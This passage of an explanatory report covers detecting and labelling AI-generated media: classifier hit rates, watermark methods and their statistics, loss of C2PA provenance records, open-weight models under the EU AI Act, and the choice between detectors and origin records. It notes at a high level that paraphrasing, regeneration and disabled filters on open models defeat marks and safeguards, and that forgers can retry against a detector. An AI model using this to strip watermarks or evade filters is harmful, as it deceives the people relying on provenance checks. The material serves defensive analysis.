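The average hit rate for video overstates how well most of the classifiers perform. The two with the highest hit rates, 98% and 100%, also flagged at least half of the videos that the researchers had replaced with blank footage. Without these two, the average is 31%, and the highest hit rate is 65%, for MiMo-V2.5.

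But the result doesn't show that video is always so hard. The average hit rate was 76% when text accompanied the video, and 93% when both text and sound did. The classifiers may have detected the harmful words without interpreting the pictures. They also caught 86% of the harmful items in another video collection.

Familiarity with the test material probably explains part of this difference. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, trained a classifier that had an F1 score of 81% on video in their own tests. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it caught every harmful item in Video-SafetyBench, which had contributed to its training data, but only 8% of the unfamiliar videos without text. Content classifiers seem to do worse on unfamiliar material, much as origin detectors do on the output of new generators. A company can reduce the problem by training its classifier on its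 own system's output, as long as it retrains the classifier when the system changes.

*Omni-UBench* covers requests from users, not output from generators, and some of its models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, are now old. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), an AI judge with a written marking scheme agreed with a human annotator on 74% of its judgments of video and 67% of those of images, so video was not the weakest medium in every test. Sound is a further gap, because existing AI evaluators focus almost entirely on silent video, as *Omni-Judge* (2026) notes.

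### Checking media against each other

Comparing two media can reveal problems that neither shows alone, such as the mismatches that gave away many posts in the study by Shen and colleagues. A company can similarly compare, for example, a video with its description, or the text an agent was told to read with the voice message it sent.

Harmful combinations are hard for software to recognise, however. One collection in *Omni-UBench* pairs harmless texts with harmless images that together convey something dangerous. A picture of a bottle of bleach with the question "How much of this should a child drink?" would be a simple example. The classifiers caught 39% of such pairs on average. Checking each medium separately can't solve this, because each item is harmless on its own.

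Agreement between media is also weak evidence of truth when one system produced them all. Suppose that a real event would yield a matching photograph and article 90% of the time, while a forger using separate tools would manage this 30% of the time. A match then makes the event three times as likely relative to a forgery:

0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

If a single system plans an article and its picture together and makes them match 90% of the time, as often as a genuine pair would, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a match is no evidence that they are genuine. Adding a voice recording and video from the same system wouldn't help. Checking for a match works again if the comparison comes from outside the system, such as another witness's photograph or the weather record for that day.

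If an AI system draws a misleading chart and writes a summary from it, the two will agree, so a company checking its own system's work has to compare the chart with the original data.

### How watermarks work in each medium

A stranger can't look up a company's records, but the company can put a signal into its output for others to find. For text, *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes "green and red lists" as the dominant method. Before choosing each token, the generator uses the preceding text and a secret key to split its vocabulary into a green and a red list, and then slightly favours green tokens. The checker recreates the lists and counts. If half of the vocabulary is green, the strength of the evidence is

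z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. A text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones by chance. If it contains 140, z is 5.7, which would happen by chance in far less than one text in a million.

Copying a text leaves the mark intact, but paraphrasing weakens it. If someone replaces 60% of the tokens and half of the new ones happen to be green, the count of green tokens falls to about 116 and z to 2.3, a level that about 1% of unmarked texts reach. The mark could weaken further, because changing a word can also change which later words count as green. Very short texts and fixed answers, such as a date, leave too few choices for a strong mark.

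An image watermark can be added during generation. The Tree-Ring method puts a circular pattern into the random noise a diffusion model starts from, and the checker runs the process backwards to recover it. Other methods add a faint pattern to a finished picture, and a neural network reads it as a string of bits. Audio watermarks change the waveform slightly, usually where louder sounds hide the change. Many video watermarks mark individual frames, and the checker combines the readings across the clip.

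*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested openly available watermarks for images, audio and video, and ranked only those that preserved at least 95% of their bits after ordinary compression. PixelSeal ranked highest overall for images and video, and AudioSeal for audio. The table adds text for comparison.

| Medium | Where the mark is | After ordinary processing | Weakness |
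|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Choice of tokens | Copying leaves it intact | Paraphrasing |
| Image | Pixels or starting noise | At least 95% of bits after JPEG at quality 75 | Regeneration by an AI model |
| Audio | Waveform | At least 95% of bits after MP3 at 128 kb/s | Some marks carry very few bits |
| Video | Frames | At least 95% of bits after H.264 at a common setting | Stronger compression |

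The video result comes from only six 2.5-second clips, so it is much less certain than the result for images. None of these figures measures resistance to deliberate attack. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, found that regeneration, in which another AI model recreates the picture, was among the most destructive attacks, especially for marks added to finished pictures. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* cites attacks that reduced detection to below 50% for three methods that mark images during generation.

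Watermark detectors can also raise false alarms. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that TrustMark detected a mark in 6% to 15% of unmarked images, depending on the version. It is safer to check for the particular bits a company uses. An unmarked image should match each bit about half the time by chance. With 256 bits, as in PixelSeal, a checker can require about 65% of them to match and still expect fewer than one false match in a million. With AudioSeal's 16 bits, even a perfect match happens by chance about once in 65,000 tries, so the test can't achieve that rate.

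### How provenance records get lost

C2PA, the industry standard for provenance records, uses a cryptographic signature to tie each record to the exact contents of the file. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that re-encoding or resizing a file, taking a screenshot of it or uploading it to a platform can remove or invalidate the record, even if nobody acts dishonestly.

C2PA allows two ways to find a lost record. A watermark can contain a key that points to it, or software can compute a fingerprint (a short description of the content) and look it up in a registry. Fingerprinting doesn't change the file, so a company could register everything its systems produce and tell outsiders whether a picture came from them.

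A larger registry makes a false match more likely. If each comparison has a one in 10 million chance of a false match, a search through 10 million images will produce one false match on average. At that rate, the best fingerprint method found 75.5% of altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use found 65%. In a separate test with both techniques, at least one of them worked for 69% of altered images, so nearly a third of the copies had no recoverable record.

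Fingerprints worked for more of the audio copies than watermarks did, but for fewer of the video copies. Adding a watermark also changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their earlier fingerprint. A company using both would therefore have to add the watermark before computing and registering the fingerprint.

Even an intact provenance record doesn't prove that a picture is truthful. A signature can be valid on a real photograph with a false caption as well as on an accurate AI-generated diagram.

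### Open-weight models and EU law

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so if separate software adds the watermark or record, the user can skip that step. Some watermarks are built into the model itself. Stable Signature, for example, trains the last stage of an image generator to mark every picture. This is harder to avoid, but a skilled user could retrain or replace that stage, or use an older model without a mark.

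Users of open models can also turn off safety filters. Giakoumoglou and colleagues turned off the external filters of five open image generators and gave them harmful prompts produced with another open model. They estimate that an attacker would need only a consumer graphics card and no special expertise. Even if a company marks and filters everything its own service produces, people can still use open models without those protections.

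According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act covers systems that generate text, audio, images or video. Providers must mark the output in a machine-readable form and ensure that others can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Within the limits of what is technically possible, the marking has to be robust, work reliably and be compatible with other companies' systems.

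The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. The marking duty now applies to those older systems too. The Act sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't prescribe a technique, so a regulator would have to decide whether a mark that survives compression but not paraphrasing or regeneration is robust enough.

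The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so providers of those systems have to comply. But a provider can't stop users from removing the marking software, and it can't recall a model that is already on thousands of computers. The law will probably have most effect on ordinary content from large services, and least on people who choose their tools in order to deceive.

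### Better detectors, origin records or other channels?

The main argument for investing in detectors is that suitable training data can improve them a lot. Shykula and colleagues retrained a video detector on one generator's fakes, and it became accurate on fakes from three others. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that image detectors trained only on harmless pictures did worse on explicit ones and that more varied training data helped, so some of the remaining failures are probably fixable. The best text detectors also almost never flag human writing. Detectors work on unmarked content and need no cooperation from whoever made it.

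The main objection is that forgers can adapt too. If a forger has access to a detector that catches 95% of fakes, about one attempt in 20 will pass. At the prices in earlier sections, 20 images would cost a few dollars at most and 20 five-second videos between $2 and $40. The forger can then publish the one that passes. Keeping the detector private makes this harder, but also prevents the public from using it.

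Origin records don't have to keep up with improving generators, since a watermark doesn't become harder to read when pictures become more realistic. A test for a company's own watermark bits can have a false-match rate below one in a million, far lower than that of any image, audio or video detector discussed above. Suppose 2,000 out of 10,000 images are AI-generated and 90% of those carry a readable mark. A checker would identify 1,800 AI-generated images, leaving 8,200 unmarked images, of which only 200 (2.4%) would be AI-generated.

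Those 200 could be the ones that matter most, because fraudsters have good reason to use an unmarked model. If people learn to trust unmarked images, such fakes might become more convincing. Marks are therefore strong evidence when present, and most useful for labelling content whose makers aren't trying to hide its origin. Signed records attached to genuine photographs could help with the rest, but only if most cameras and platforms preserve those records.

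Others argue for verifying the claim or the person through another channel, regardless of whether AI produced the material. The documented frauds are the best evidence for this, since calling the person back would probably have exposed most of them. For news, the equivalent is to look for independent witnesses or records of the event.

This approach takes time and requires a channel that the forger doesn't control. A bank can call a customer, but someone scrolling through a news feed can't call every person shown in a video. Verification also comes too late when the harm doesn't depend on people believing the content. A fake sexual image can humiliate its subject even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count such images among the documented harms of AI-generated content, although data on how common they are is limited. To prevent them, the generator's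 operator has to check requests and output before release, while it still has the original prompt and the uncompressed file.
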